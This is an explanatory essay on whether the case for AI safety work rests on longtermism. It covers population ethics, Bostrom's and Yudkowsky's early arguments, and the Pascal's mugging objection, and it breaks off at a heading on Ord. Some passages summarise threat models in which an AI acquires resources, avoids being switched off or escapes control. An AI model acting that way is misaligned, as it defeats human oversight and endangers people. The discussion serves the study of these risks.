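# Does AI safety work depend on longtermism? The arguments, their history and what motivates researchers

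## What longtermism claims and what it would mean for AI safety to depend on it

AI safety work is research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophe. Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority today. Many early arguments for AI safety work were longtermist. An AI that wiped out humanity would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing, and many early writers considered the loss of those generations much the greater of the two. Other people hold that the danger to those now alive is reason enough to do the work. The disagreement matters in practice because longtermism rests on contested moral philosophy. If the case for AI safety depends on longtermism, people who reject that philosophy have grounds for rejecting the case.

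### Longtermism, weak and strong

The philosopher William MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per dollar or per hour. His book *What We Owe the Future* brought longtermism to a wide public in 2022. That year, in a reply to Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), he defined longtermism as the view that protecting the interests of future generations is *a* key moral priority of our time, and strong longtermism as the view that it is *the* key moral priority. Someone who holds only the weaker version can rank poverty or animal welfare alongside or above the far future.

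The book's wording is slightly different. In it, MacAskill writes of "positively influencing the longterm future", according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism*, and he used nearly the same words in a Publishers Weekly interview, *Future People Count* (2022). Academics still define the view almost identically, as Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) do in *Essays on Longtermism*. They add that familiar calls for long-term thinking about climate or poverty look decades or perhaps a century ahead, while longtermists think about thousands or even millions of years.

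According to the Centre for Effective Altruism, longtermism rests on three claims: future people matter morally, there could be a very large number of them, and people today can affect how their lives go. The second claim is mostly arithmetic. A typical mammalian species lasts about a million years. If humanity does the same at its present size, there will be 80 trillion future people, or ten thousand for each of the 8 billion alive today.

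The claim about what people today can affect is empirical and easy to overlook. The philosopher Hilary Greaves once suggested a thinner definition of longtermism, on which an outcome has the same intrinsic value whenever it occurs. MacAskill thought this too broad, in a passage quoted by a commenter on david_reinstein's *Can we agree on a better name than 'near-termist'?* (2022). A person could hold the view Greaves described and still believe that nothing anyone does now will predictably help people a thousand years on. That person would not be a longtermist in MacAskill's sense. Longtermists may also depend on AI risk at least as much as AI safety researchers depend on longtermism. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe that longtermists usually rest their case on a handful of far-future risks. AI is one of the usual examples.

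### Two ways to count an extinction

How bad it would be if everyone died depends on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will ever live. Two positions matter most for AI safety.

*Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023) defines the total view as the claim that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. An outcome's value is the number of people multiplied by their average well-being. A world of 100 people at level 10 is exactly as good as a world of 200 people at level 5, since each contains 1,000 units. On this view, adding a happy person is an improvement in itself, even if nobody else benefits.

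On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. It is therefore no loss if a possible person is never born, because there is nobody for whom that is bad. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized the view as, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

Two imaginary Earths, each with 8 billion inhabitants, show how the two views differ. On the first, a virus has already made everyone sterile, so no more children will be born. On the second, humanity would otherwise survive for a million years, and 80 trillion more people would live good lives. The same catastrophe then kills everyone on both planets. On a person-affecting view, the two events are equally terrible because each kills 8 billion people. On the total view, the second Earth also loses the 80 trillion future lives, so the deaths of the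 living make up roughly one ten-thousandth of the damage there.

Both sides count the deaths that extinction would cause. In a 2003 passage quoted in *Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that on a person-affecting version of utilitarianism, extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse. On that view, killing everyone on Earth would still be bad because of the harm to the people killed.

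Both views have awkward consequences. The total view leads to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any world of people with wonderful lives, there is a better one in which a vast population has lives barely worth living. The simplest person-affecting views imply that an empty world is better than one where nearly everybody thrives but a few people have a rare disease that makes life not worth living. These views count the miserable lives against a world but don't count the happy lives in its favor. Chappell and colleagues, writing as utilitarians, reject person-affecting views partly for this reason. Other moral philosophers find neutrality about new lives much easier to accept.

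Longtermism is broader than the total view applied to the future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) say in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that their argument holds under several different assumptions in population ethics. *Paper summary*, a digest of that article, explains that this is because preventing extinction is only one way to affect the far future. Somebody with a person-affecting view may care a great deal about how life goes for people living in a thousand years. Some people with this view also hold that creating a miserable life is bad even though creating a happy one is not good, which gives them strong reason to fear a future full of suffering. An AI that left humanity alive under a permanent tyranny would trouble them for longtermist reasons, even though they see no loss in people never being born.

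### The long term inside "existential risk"

Writers on AI safety often say "existential risk" where others would say "extinction", but the term is broader. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction (both definitions are quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*). Existential catastrophes therefore include extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a regime that fixes its values in place for good.

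The definition therefore already refers to the long term. *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism*, a forum post, uses this to object to its author's earlier argument that the case for reducing existential risk could do without longtermism. The post concludes that the earlier argument was only partly right, because anyone can see why 8 billion deaths are bad, but the other items on the list count as catastrophes only by reference to what humanity might have become. Commenters replied that an irreversible technological collapse would be dreadful for people living through it. The response was that many other things would be dreadful too, and that giving this one priority requires some concern for the distant future.

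The definitional point proves less than the post's title suggests. Even if a term defines an event by one feature, people can oppose the event because of another, and extinction ends humanity's potential by killing everyone. The objection is stronger when people alive at the time are unharmed. If AI helped a government freeze its institutions forever, but life under that government was tolerable, a longtermist might think most of the future's value had been lost, while people living then might notice little.

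People who count only present lives and longtermists who hold the total view can also disagree about how much worse extinction is than near-extinction. A disaster that killed 99% of 8 billion people would leave 80 million alive. If those people died too, someone who counts only present lives would see a small addition to the nearly 8 billion deaths. A longtermist who holds the total view may see the loss of the survivors as most of the tragedy, since they could have rebuilt and had descendants for a million years.

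### A reason rather than a date

The word "longtermist" can wrongly suggest that longtermists worry about distant events. In the discussion under david_reinstein's post, Peter Wildeford pointed out how odd it was that "longtermists" working on AI thought there was a real chance of total doom within 15 years, while "neartermists" were funding deworming or new charter cities, whose benefits were 20 to 50 years away.

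The label "longtermist" describes a reason for caring about an event. A longtermist may care more about an event ten years away than about anything else in history, because its effects would last. Deworming a child has benefits that last for decades, and its supporters can value all of them without considering the far future. Burying nuclear waste to protect people ten thousand years from now is done for a longtermist reason and also concerns a distant date, which is perhaps what most people picture when they first hear the word.

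The confusion affects how researchers describe themselves. The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote in a comment collected in *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies* that he framed his research agenda explicitly around existential risk because he did not regard it as a far-off concern that people could put off. A forecast of early danger does not show whether a researcher is a longtermist, since someone who expects dangerous AI by 2030 may be one or may never have given the far future much thought.

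### Justifying, motivating, persuading

Philosophers of action distinguish the reasons that favour doing something from the reasons that move a person to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but the government may impose it partly because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Learning about the shares would help a voter understand the politicians' motives, but not judge whether the tax is a good idea.

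For AI safety, this separates two questions that people often run together:

- Does the case for the work need a longtermist premise? This is a matter of argument, together with estimates of how large the risk is and how much anyone can reduce it.
- What in fact moves the people who do the work? Here the evidence has to come from surveys, interviews and what researchers write about themselves.

Another question is which case persuades other people, such as voters, ministers, or students choosing a career. Answering it requires testing messages on audiences, because a sound argument can fail to persuade them and a slogan can succeed even if it is nobody's real reason.

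AI safety work could depend on longtermism for its justification, its researchers' motivation, its public advocacy, any combination of these, or none. A researcher might be motivated by concern for trillions of future people even though the danger to her own children would be enough to justify her work. A campaigner who cares most about the far future might talk to parliament only about the next twenty years.

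An exchange in the same 2022 discussion shows how easily questions about motive and justification get confused. david_reinstein wrote that longtermists working on AI care about doom in 15 years because it would rule out a vast happy future, not because it would be bad for people alive today. This is a claim about motive. Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety, replied that he cares a lot about harm to people alive today, and added that this harm is enough to justify the work, given beliefs common in the field. The first part of his reply reports his own motive. The second is a claim about justification, and whether it is true doesn't depend on what motivates him.

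### What the case is supposed to establish

People who agree on the question may still have different conclusions in mind. The weakest is that AI risk deserves far more effort than it gets. A stronger one is that working on AI risk is the best use of an altruist's money or career. A third, separate conclusion is that AI development should be slowed.

Justifying more AI safety work requires showing that the extra effort would be worth its cost. Showing that it is the best use of resources is harder, because the work must do more good than every alternative, including cheap ways of saving lives now. If AI would speed up medicine, slowing it down means that some people now alive will die waiting for better treatments. How heavily those deaths weigh against a lower risk of extinction depends partly on whose lives are counted. Whether the argument depends on longtermism may therefore differ for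 each conclusion.

In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022), the journalist Matthew Yglesias argued that nobody needs unusual philosophy to want to avert a likely extinction within decades, and that the contentious question is whether extinction is likely. He also reported the forecaster Eli Lifland's view that making existential risk the top priority does require counting the interests of future people. The two positions are compatible, since a problem can deserve a great deal of attention without being the top priority.

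Suppose a $10 billion programme would cut the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and a health charity can save a life for $5,000. These figures are made up to illustrate the argument.

| | AI programme, $10 billion | Health charity, $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths prevented among people now alive | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Expected future lives made possible, at 80 trillion if humanity survives | 8 billion | not counted |

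The AI programme costs $12,500 per death prevented, so it is well worth funding for any government willing to pay $1 million to prevent one. Present lives alone are enough to justify the programme but not to rank it first, because the charity prevents more than twice as many deaths per dollar. Counting the 8 billion future lives reverses the ranking, at least if humanity survives for its full million years and the charity has no comparable effect on the far future. If the programme were ten times as effective, it would prevent 8 million expected deaths among people alive today and beat the charity even without counting future generations.

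Two reasons can each be enough to support the same conclusion. When a city replaces its lead water pipes, children drinking the water today benefit, and so do children not yet born. If either benefit would cover the cost, a taxpayer who cares about only one of the two groups should still vote for the work. If an argument refuted one of the reasons, the other would still be enough. Showing that AI safety does not depend on longtermism therefore requires only another reason that supports the same conclusion on its own, not a refutation of longtermism.

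Whether a reason for working on AI safety is sufficient depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. One commenter under *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* wrote that for a longtermist, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI catastrophe within 30 years would still make it an extremely important problem, perhaps the most important. The commenter added that for the problem to be urgent for people now alive, the probability would need to be something like 1% or tens of percent. A sceptic who argues that the probability is low may therefore defeat the argument based on people now alive but not the longtermist one.

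People who agree that a danger deserves money can also disagree about how to spend it. A sealed refuge for a few thousand people would do almost nothing for the 8 billion outside, but a longtermist might value it more than a measure that saved a hundred million lives in a disaster that humanity would survive anyway.

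## 1996 to 2014: how Bostrom and Yudkowsky linked AI risk to the far future

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, produced much of the early writing on the danger of superintelligent AI. Bostrom wrote the argument that the longtermist case for AI safety rests on, although he applied it to extinction in general and had a different argument for people who care only about those already alive. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. He started from other concerns and at first wanted superintelligence to arrive sooner.

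### Yudkowsky's early case for speed

In November 1996, aged 17, Yudkowsky told a mailing list about a new essay, "Staring into the Singularity". By "the Singularity" he meant the arrival of minds smarter than human ones. His announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

Yudkowsky explained why he thought the Singularity was close in the essay's opening lines, which Papworth (2005) quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. He argued that computing speed doubles every two years. Once AIs as capable as people do the research, the first doubling still takes two years, but the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years. Using estimates of the brain's processing power,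 Yudkowsky arrived at a date of 2021 and said he would like to do it sooner.

A later revision of the essay gives a humanitarian reason for the hurry. Yudkowsky wrote that he had had enough of disease, old age, hunger and a death rate of 150,000 people a day, and that superintelligence could end all of it. This reason does not depend on future generations. If superintelligence would stop people dying, another 150,000 people would die for each day it was delayed.

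Yudkowsky gave a stranger motive in a 1996 message, *Re: Singularity-worship*. He had been unable to work out the meaning of life, so he had made it his goal to find it through the Singularity. He expected a mind that questioned all its goals to reason in the same way and therefore to behave ethically. He thought superintelligences would know if human lives had objective meaning, and if lives had none, he did not, ethically speaking, care whether the superintelligences ground people up for spare atoms.

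Two years later, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) admitted that he had got large parts of the essay wrong. He still thought superintelligences would be ethical, but now thought they might take humanity apart for efficiency anyway. He wanted to go ahead regardless. Some generation would eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, he wrote, and he asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater. This differs from the present-lives argument because Yudkowsky was prepared to sacrifice everyone alive, and from longtermism as MacAskill would later define it because he made no estimate of how many future people might benefit.

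Yudkowsky turned to safety around the time the Singularity Institute opened. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had proposed an institution to bring about superintelligence. A year after the institute's founding, his technical report for it, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), set out the design features an AI would need to be benevolent. In the April 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), he recalled once being sure that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical and that its ethics would amount to kindness and love. He now thought the first claim was probably true and the second unknown.

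Yudkowsky had stopped assuming that a more intelligent mind would be kinder to people, and concluded that somebody would have to design it to be kind. He could have reached that conclusion, and feared the consequences of getting the design wrong, without any view on the value of people who do not yet exist.

### AI on Bostrom's list of existential risks

Bostrom began with the full range of threats to humanity's future. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk much as Ord later would, and sorted these risks into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", humanity survives but can never develop further. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a small part of what would have been desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually loses whatever made it valuable.

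AI appears among both the bangs and the shrieks. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. His example is an AI that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The shrieks include a superintelligence that takes over and pursues faulty goals, and a small group that uses the first superintelligence to impose its own values on everyone. Bostrom thought a conventional war between humans and human-like robots extremely unlikely.

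The calculating-device example does not depend on the far future. It requires a mistaken goal and an AI powerful enough to carry it out, and the person who asked the question then dies however many descendants humanity would have had. Bostrom's point that people cannot learn to manage such risks by trial and error, because the first error may be the last, does not depend on the far future either.

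Bostrom brought in the far future when he discussed how much these dangers matter. Even the worst disasters of the past, he wrote, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. He thought it misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and added that even a probability of about 1% would deserve very serious attention because so much was at stake. From this he derived a rule of thumb he called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster.

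Bostrom argued on safety grounds for developing superintelligence sooner rather than later. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early could help manage other dangers, especially nanotechnology.

### The arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste"

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how much potential value is lost for each year that space colonisation is delayed. The loss arises because stars are burning with nobody there to use the energy, which an advanced civilisation could use to support people living good lives.

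He first considered a published speculation, by Milan Ćirković, that a century's delay costs at least 10^46 potential lives. Ćirković's figure assumes that a civilisation could put all the lost energy to productive use, which no known technology comes close to doing. Bostrom wanted a lower bound, so he did his own calculation:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars.
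2. With advanced nanotechnology, the resources around one star could power about 10^42 computer operations per second, or 10^55 for the whole supercluster.
3. A human brain performs roughly 10^17 operations per second or fewer, and simulating its surroundings would not add much.
4. Dividing 10^55 by 10^17 gives 10^38 simulated people living at once.

If each simulated life lasts about a century, a century's delay means about 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10^28 fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

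Because many readers will doubt that a computer could run a person, Bostrom added a version with only biological humans. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, and each second of delay would lose more than 10^13 (ten trillion) potential lives, over a thousand times the world's present population.

| | Alive at once in the supercluster | Potential lives lost per second of delay |
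|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 10^38 | about 10^29 |
| Biological humans only | 10^23 | over 10^13 |

Bostrom compares delaying colonisation with never achieving it, and concludes that preventing failure matters much more than developing technology as fast as possible. His argument still gives a reason for speed, because bringing colonisation forward by a single second would create more lives than any ordinary charity could save.

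Suppose the supercluster would remain usable for a round one billion years, or ten million centuries. At 10^38 lives per century, a successful civilisation would contain 10^45 lives. Reducing the chance of losing all of them by one percentage point would save 10^43 expected lives. Each century of delay loses 10^38 lives, so the reduction in risk is worth 100,000 centuries of delay, or 10 million years. Bostrom could say "over 10 million" because galaxies actually last for several billion years.

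The size of the population cancels out when comparing safety with speed. With biological humans, the total falls to 10^30 lives and a century's delay would lose 10^23, but reducing existential risk by one percentage point is still worth a delay of 10 million years. Rejecting the figure of 10^38 as absurd therefore doesn't undermine the preference for safety over speed. That preference depends on how long the future would last compared with the delays people could cause, which Bostrom put at years or decades. The population figures do matter when comparing existential risk reduction with other good causes, such as curing disease.

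Bostrom concluded that for standard utilitarians, "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. Standard utilitarians here are people who hold the total view, and the conclusion depends on holding something like it. Bostrom argued that the conditions are fairly loose. Someone who values friendship, achievement or beauty rather than pleasure would reach the same result, provided that they think a good life counts for no less because there are many others or because it comes later. The conclusion would still hold with some discounting of later goods. He also assumed that future lives would be worth living and set aside the possibility of affecting infinitely many people, which causes trouble for any theory that adds up well-being.

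*Astronomical Waste* does not discuss AI as a danger. It mentions "singularity" once, as something that might help people now alive to live much longer. To get a case for AI safety, a reader has to combine its 2003 argument about how bad an existential catastrophe would be with the 2002 claim that AI might cause one. Bostrom cites the earlier paper, so readers could make that connection, but they could just as well use the 2003 argument to support work on pandemics or asteroids.

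### What follows for people already alive

The fourth and last part of the article discusses the person-affecting view, which in practice comes close to counting only people who are already alive. Almost any action with large effects on the future changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, so different people are born. On this view, the fact that different people would be born gives nobody a general moral reason to act. Bostrom mentions one exception, for fetuses and fertilised eggs that may become people.

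Bostrom considered two cases. In the first, nobody now alive has any real chance of living long enough to enjoy the resources of the wider universe. Sudden extinction would then cut some six billion lives short by an average of about 40 years each, a loss of 240 billion years of life. Bostrom thought this comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would therefore be very important, but it would not dominate everything else. Where a person should put her efforts would depend on detailed calculations of where she could do the most good, which he did not attempt.

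This is already a version of the present-lives argument, although later readers treat the article it comes from as the classic statement of the opposite case. The argument does not show that AI safety is the best use of money. On the figures above, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point saves 60 million expected lives, so whether AI safety is the best use depends on how much that reduction costs and what else the money could buy.

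In the second case, some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, either because medicine halts ageing or because a technological singularity occurs within their lifetimes. Bostrom argued that technology forecasts have a poor record, so we should not be too confident that this won't happen. He suggested that assigning it a probability below about 1% would be unwarranted.

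Extra wealth does little for people who already have enough, and Bostrom observed that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But future technology might turn resources into well-being in new ways, by expanding people's mental capacities or extending their lives to perhaps billions of subjective years. If the value of those extra years does not fall off sharply, the expected benefit to people now alive is astronomical, even if their chance of receiving it is small.

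Extinction would then be far worse for existing people than the loss of 40 years each, because it would take away their chance at all this. But they would benefit only if they lived long enough. This matters to a person-affecting utilitarian, whereas a total utilitarian is satisfied if humanity eventually colonises the supercluster, whoever is around by then. The person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk that today's people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe that destroys the species, and the first risk gives her a reason to want technology sooner.

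The two views differ greatly on how much a ten-year delay to superintelligence must reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives a world death rate of 150,000 people a day, the same figure as in Yudkowsky's essay. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. About 550 million people would then die because of the delay, or 9% of a population of six billion. If each death counts equally, the delay is worthwhile for existing people only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 9 percentage points. For a total utilitarian who expects the future to last a billion years, a cut of 0.000001 percentage points would be enough. If superintelligence prevented far fewer deaths, the threshold for existing people would be much lower, but still vastly higher than the total utilitarian's.

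Bostrom had noticed this conflict a year earlier, in the 2002 paper. He observed that if a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of those people would be dead by then. He called the underlying question a profound problem about value and left it unresolved. He returned to it in a 2026 paper on when to develop superintelligence.

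### The case for danger, 2008 to 2014

By the late 2000s Bostrom and Yudkowsky were working on the same problem. In 2008 Yudkowsky published the chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" in a volume that Bostrom edited with Ćirković. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of posts on strategy, included the chapter among its core readings.

The chapter is about how an AI could come to kill people and why researchers might fail to see it coming. Yudkowsky argued that people expect an artificial mind to resemble a human one, but that human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds. An AI that doesn't hate people could still kill them if it has no concern for them and has another use for the atoms they are made of. Its designers could fail technically, by building something that does not do what they intended, or philosophically, by building what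 they intended when that was a bad idea.

He also expected events to move quickly. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the reasoning to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine smart enough to improve itself would then find further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. People might get little warning and no second chance, and none of the steps in this argument involves future generations.

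Yudkowsky wrote another chapter in the same volume, about the biases that distort judgment of global risks. He had noticed that people who would never think of hurting a child could hear about human extinction and reply that perhaps the species did not deserve to survive. Very large numbers of deaths seemed to put them in a different frame of mind, in which they no longer saw the deaths as bad. His remedy was to remember that the victims would be people. His writing on ageing shows the same attitude. In the notes on his own essays, he asks why the rule that life is good and death is bad should reverse at a certain age.

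Yudkowsky also cared about the far future. In his 2009 essay "Value Is Fragile", he argued that a future shaped by an AI without a detailed inheritance of human values would contain almost nothing of worth. Such an AI could fill the galaxy with complicated machinery, and there might be nobody there to enjoy anything. This argument concerns what would happen after humanity lost control, possibly for billions of years, so it gives longtermists a reason to work on AI even if everyone now alive were safe.

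Bostrom, meanwhile, made his argument about stakes more extreme. "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) gives several estimates of how many people the future could hold. The highest, about 10^52 lives of ordinary length, includes space travel and simulated minds. The lowest, about 10^16 lives, leaves both out and assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. Even on the lowest estimate, reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. The same reduction is worth 70 lives if only the seven billion people alive in 2013 are counted, so practically all of the value comes from people who do not yet exist.

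In the 2013 paper, Bostrom also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought of humanity's future as a vast shared project that present people have reason to carry on. Bostrom suggests, too, that the living may have a duty to look after what their ancestors handed down. Both ideas concern the long term, but neither depends on the utilitarian arithmetic of multiplying tiny probabilities by 10^16.

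*Superintelligence* (2014) brought the two strands together in one book and reached a far wider audience. It bases its argument that AI is dangerous on two main claims. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable AI need not share people's goals. The second is that AIs with very different final goals would tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, because those help with nearly any goal. In a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher described the three kinds of "malignant failure" that Bostrom thought might follow. In "perverse instantiation", an AI satisfies the goal its programmers gave it in a way they would hate. In "infrastructure profusion", it turns everything within reach into equipment for pursuing its goal. In "mind crime", it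 mistreats conscious beings that it simulates.

Someone who cared only about people already born by 2014 could accept this whole account. Bostrom did calculate what the resources available in space could support, this time arriving at 10^58 possible simulated lives, but that figure measures how much is at stake and doesn't affect the probability that an AI escapes control. Mind crime is partly an exception to the focus on human deaths, because its victims might be beings that do not exist until the AI creates them.

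The book also returns to the question in the last part of *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom observed that a person-affecting perspective gives more reason to hurry towards dangerous technologies, because by default nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century. From an impersonal perspective, on which it does not matter whose lives are good, that reason largely disappears. More than ten years after the original article, he still thought the two perspectives led to different recommendations.

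### The comparison with Pascal's wager

Claims about a millionth of a percentage point resemble Pascal's wager. In the 17th century Blaise Pascal argued that a person should bet on God's existence because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, however unlikely the reward may be. Most people think this argument is flawed. If AI safety is worthwhile only because a tiny chance of helping is multiplied by 10^38 lives, the case for it may be flawed in the same way.

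Both men had helped sharpen the objection. In 2007 Yudkowsky described "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if the victim refuses. The stranger can make up for any small probability the victim gives to the threat by increasing the number of people. Bostrom published a version in the philosophy journal *Analysis* in 2009. An agent who simply multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results, as *Astronomical Waste* recommends, seems bound to hand over the money.

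In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that when an estimate of a charity's impact is mostly guesswork, even a very high figure should barely change anyone's prior view of how much good a donation can do. The following year, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he criticised the institute directly, including its past competence. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had not yet been clearly answered in writing.

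Yudkowsky replied that he rejected Pascalian reasoning too. In "Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse" (2013), he wrote that anyone who plans a life around a one-in-10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certainly doomed in practice. He discussed the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10%, and Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. A 10% chance calls for action by ordinary standards, and treating it as negligible merely because the event sounds strange can lead to trouble.

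In a second post that year, "Pascal's Muggle", Yudkowsky examined a theoretical proposal by the economist Robin Hanson that the more people a hypothesis puts at one person's mercy, the less likely that person should consider it before seeing any evidence. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of 10^38 others, so anyone who appears to be in that position should suspect a mistake. The probability falls as fast as the number of supposed victims grows, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. Yudkowsky found this promising but worried that it might make a person refuse to believe even excellent evidence.

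In a LessWrong comment from this period, Yudkowsky put the odds that badly built AI would wipe out humanity above 10%. He added that if someone could show the chance was below 1%, that would be a reason to drop AI and work on other neglected existential risks, such as nanotechnology. His case for working on AI therefore did not rest on a tiny probability of vast stakes. By the time of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, he thought catastrophe was close to certain if anyone built superintelligence with existing methods.

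The comment is also evidence that Yudkowsky linked AI risk to the far future. If he had dropped AI, he would have turned to another threat to humanity's survival, and he did not list malaria as an option. Someone who cared only about deaths among people already alive would have wanted to compare malaria with that other threat.

His answer doesn't address the objection that a single donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe may be minute, even if the catastrophe is quite likely. Suppose a $1 billion programme would lower the risk by one percentage point. A $1,000 donation would pay for a millionth of the programme and so lower the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, the same reduction as in Bostrom's 2013 example. But nobody thinks it Pascalian to pay for a millionth of a flood barrier that has a decent chance of holding. In this hypothetical case, the donation would save an expected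 70 or 80 people now alive, without counting future generations. The objection is stronger when the whole programme has only a tiny chance of working, and when the estimate of that chance is a guess.

Bostrom's writings are more exposed than Yudkowsky's to the objection about relying on tiny probabilities. *Astronomical Waste* commits a utilitarian to acting on "even the slightest effect" on the probability of colonising space, and his 2013 paper uses tiny probabilities on purpose. But he never thought existential risk itself was tiny, and in 2002 he put it at 25% or more. He used the small numbers to show how much the total view would require of someone who accepted it, and his case that the danger was real didn't depend on them.

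### How the argument changed in other hands

Later readers mainly took from Bostrom his point about how large the future could be. In his article, "astronomical waste" means the good that humanity forgoes by delaying space colonization. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry for effective altruists, points out that writers who cite the article in support of longtermism usually mean the good lost if humanity never colonizes space, or does so badly. The researcher Carl Shulman, for instance, used the phrase in 2012 for what would be lost if an asteroid made humanity extinct.

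Drawing on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the entry explains why the original meaning matters less. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so a year's delay probably loses no more than about one part in 10 billion of its value. A decade's delay would lose perhaps a billionth. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade means an expected loss of a thousandth, which is a million times as much. Readers who accept the total view therefore had good reason to focus on the part about extinction rather than the part about delay.

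The entry sets out the argument for safety over speed but doesn't mention that Bostrom gave a different answer for person-affecting utilitarians, who give priority to people already alive. It directs readers to a 2018 post by Gregory Lewis on the person-affecting value of reducing existential risk.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in the book *Calamity Theory*, treats the 2002 paper as foundational and objects that its definition of existential risk is far too narrow, because it excludes disasters that cause mass suffering but leave humanity able to recover. Bostrom had written that calling a disaster endurable did not mean that it was acceptable or that it was not very serious. Still, his maxipok rule is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential disasters, so it gives no weight to a war that kills a hundred million people unless the war makes such a disaster more likely.

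Bostrom himself linked AI risk to the far future in print, using numerical estimates, and he meant the link to decide how altruists should set their priorities. Yudkowsky linked the two more loosely. His writing on AI shows strong concern for the future of the universe, but his case for danger uses ordinary probabilities, and the outcome he warns of is everyone's death. Neither argued that only people who hold the total view should worry about AI. That impression comes more from readers who turned a conditional argument about utilitarians into the standard reason for working on AI risk.

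## 2015 to 2021: longtermism gets a name and becomes a standard case for funding AI safety

William MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017, fourteen years after Bostrom published *Astronomical Waste*. Until then, effective altruists who shared Bostrom's priorities mostly described themselves as people interested in reducing existential risk. Toby Ord was writing a book on the subject, and he and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had started discussing a better term.

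MacAskill explained his choice in July 2019. The old label was jargon, and people tended to think it meant only extinction. It also covered the wrong group, because people can care about the long-term future but work on something other than existential risk, such as improving political institutions before they become fixed. People can also want to reduce existential risk without caring much about the long term, if they think that extinction is likely this century and that people can do a lot to prevent it. MacAskill therefore accepted, while he was naming longtermism, that concern for the present generation could lead someone to the same priority.

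His 2017 definition held that the value of our actions depends most on their effects on the very long-run future, which is roughly what he now calls strong longtermism. By 2019 he preferred to use "longtermism" on its own for a weaker view. He expected the public to accept that the long-term future is one important priority but to resist the claim that it outranks everything else. He pointed out that environmentalists don't say protecting the environment always comes first.

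### Ord's case in *The Precipice*

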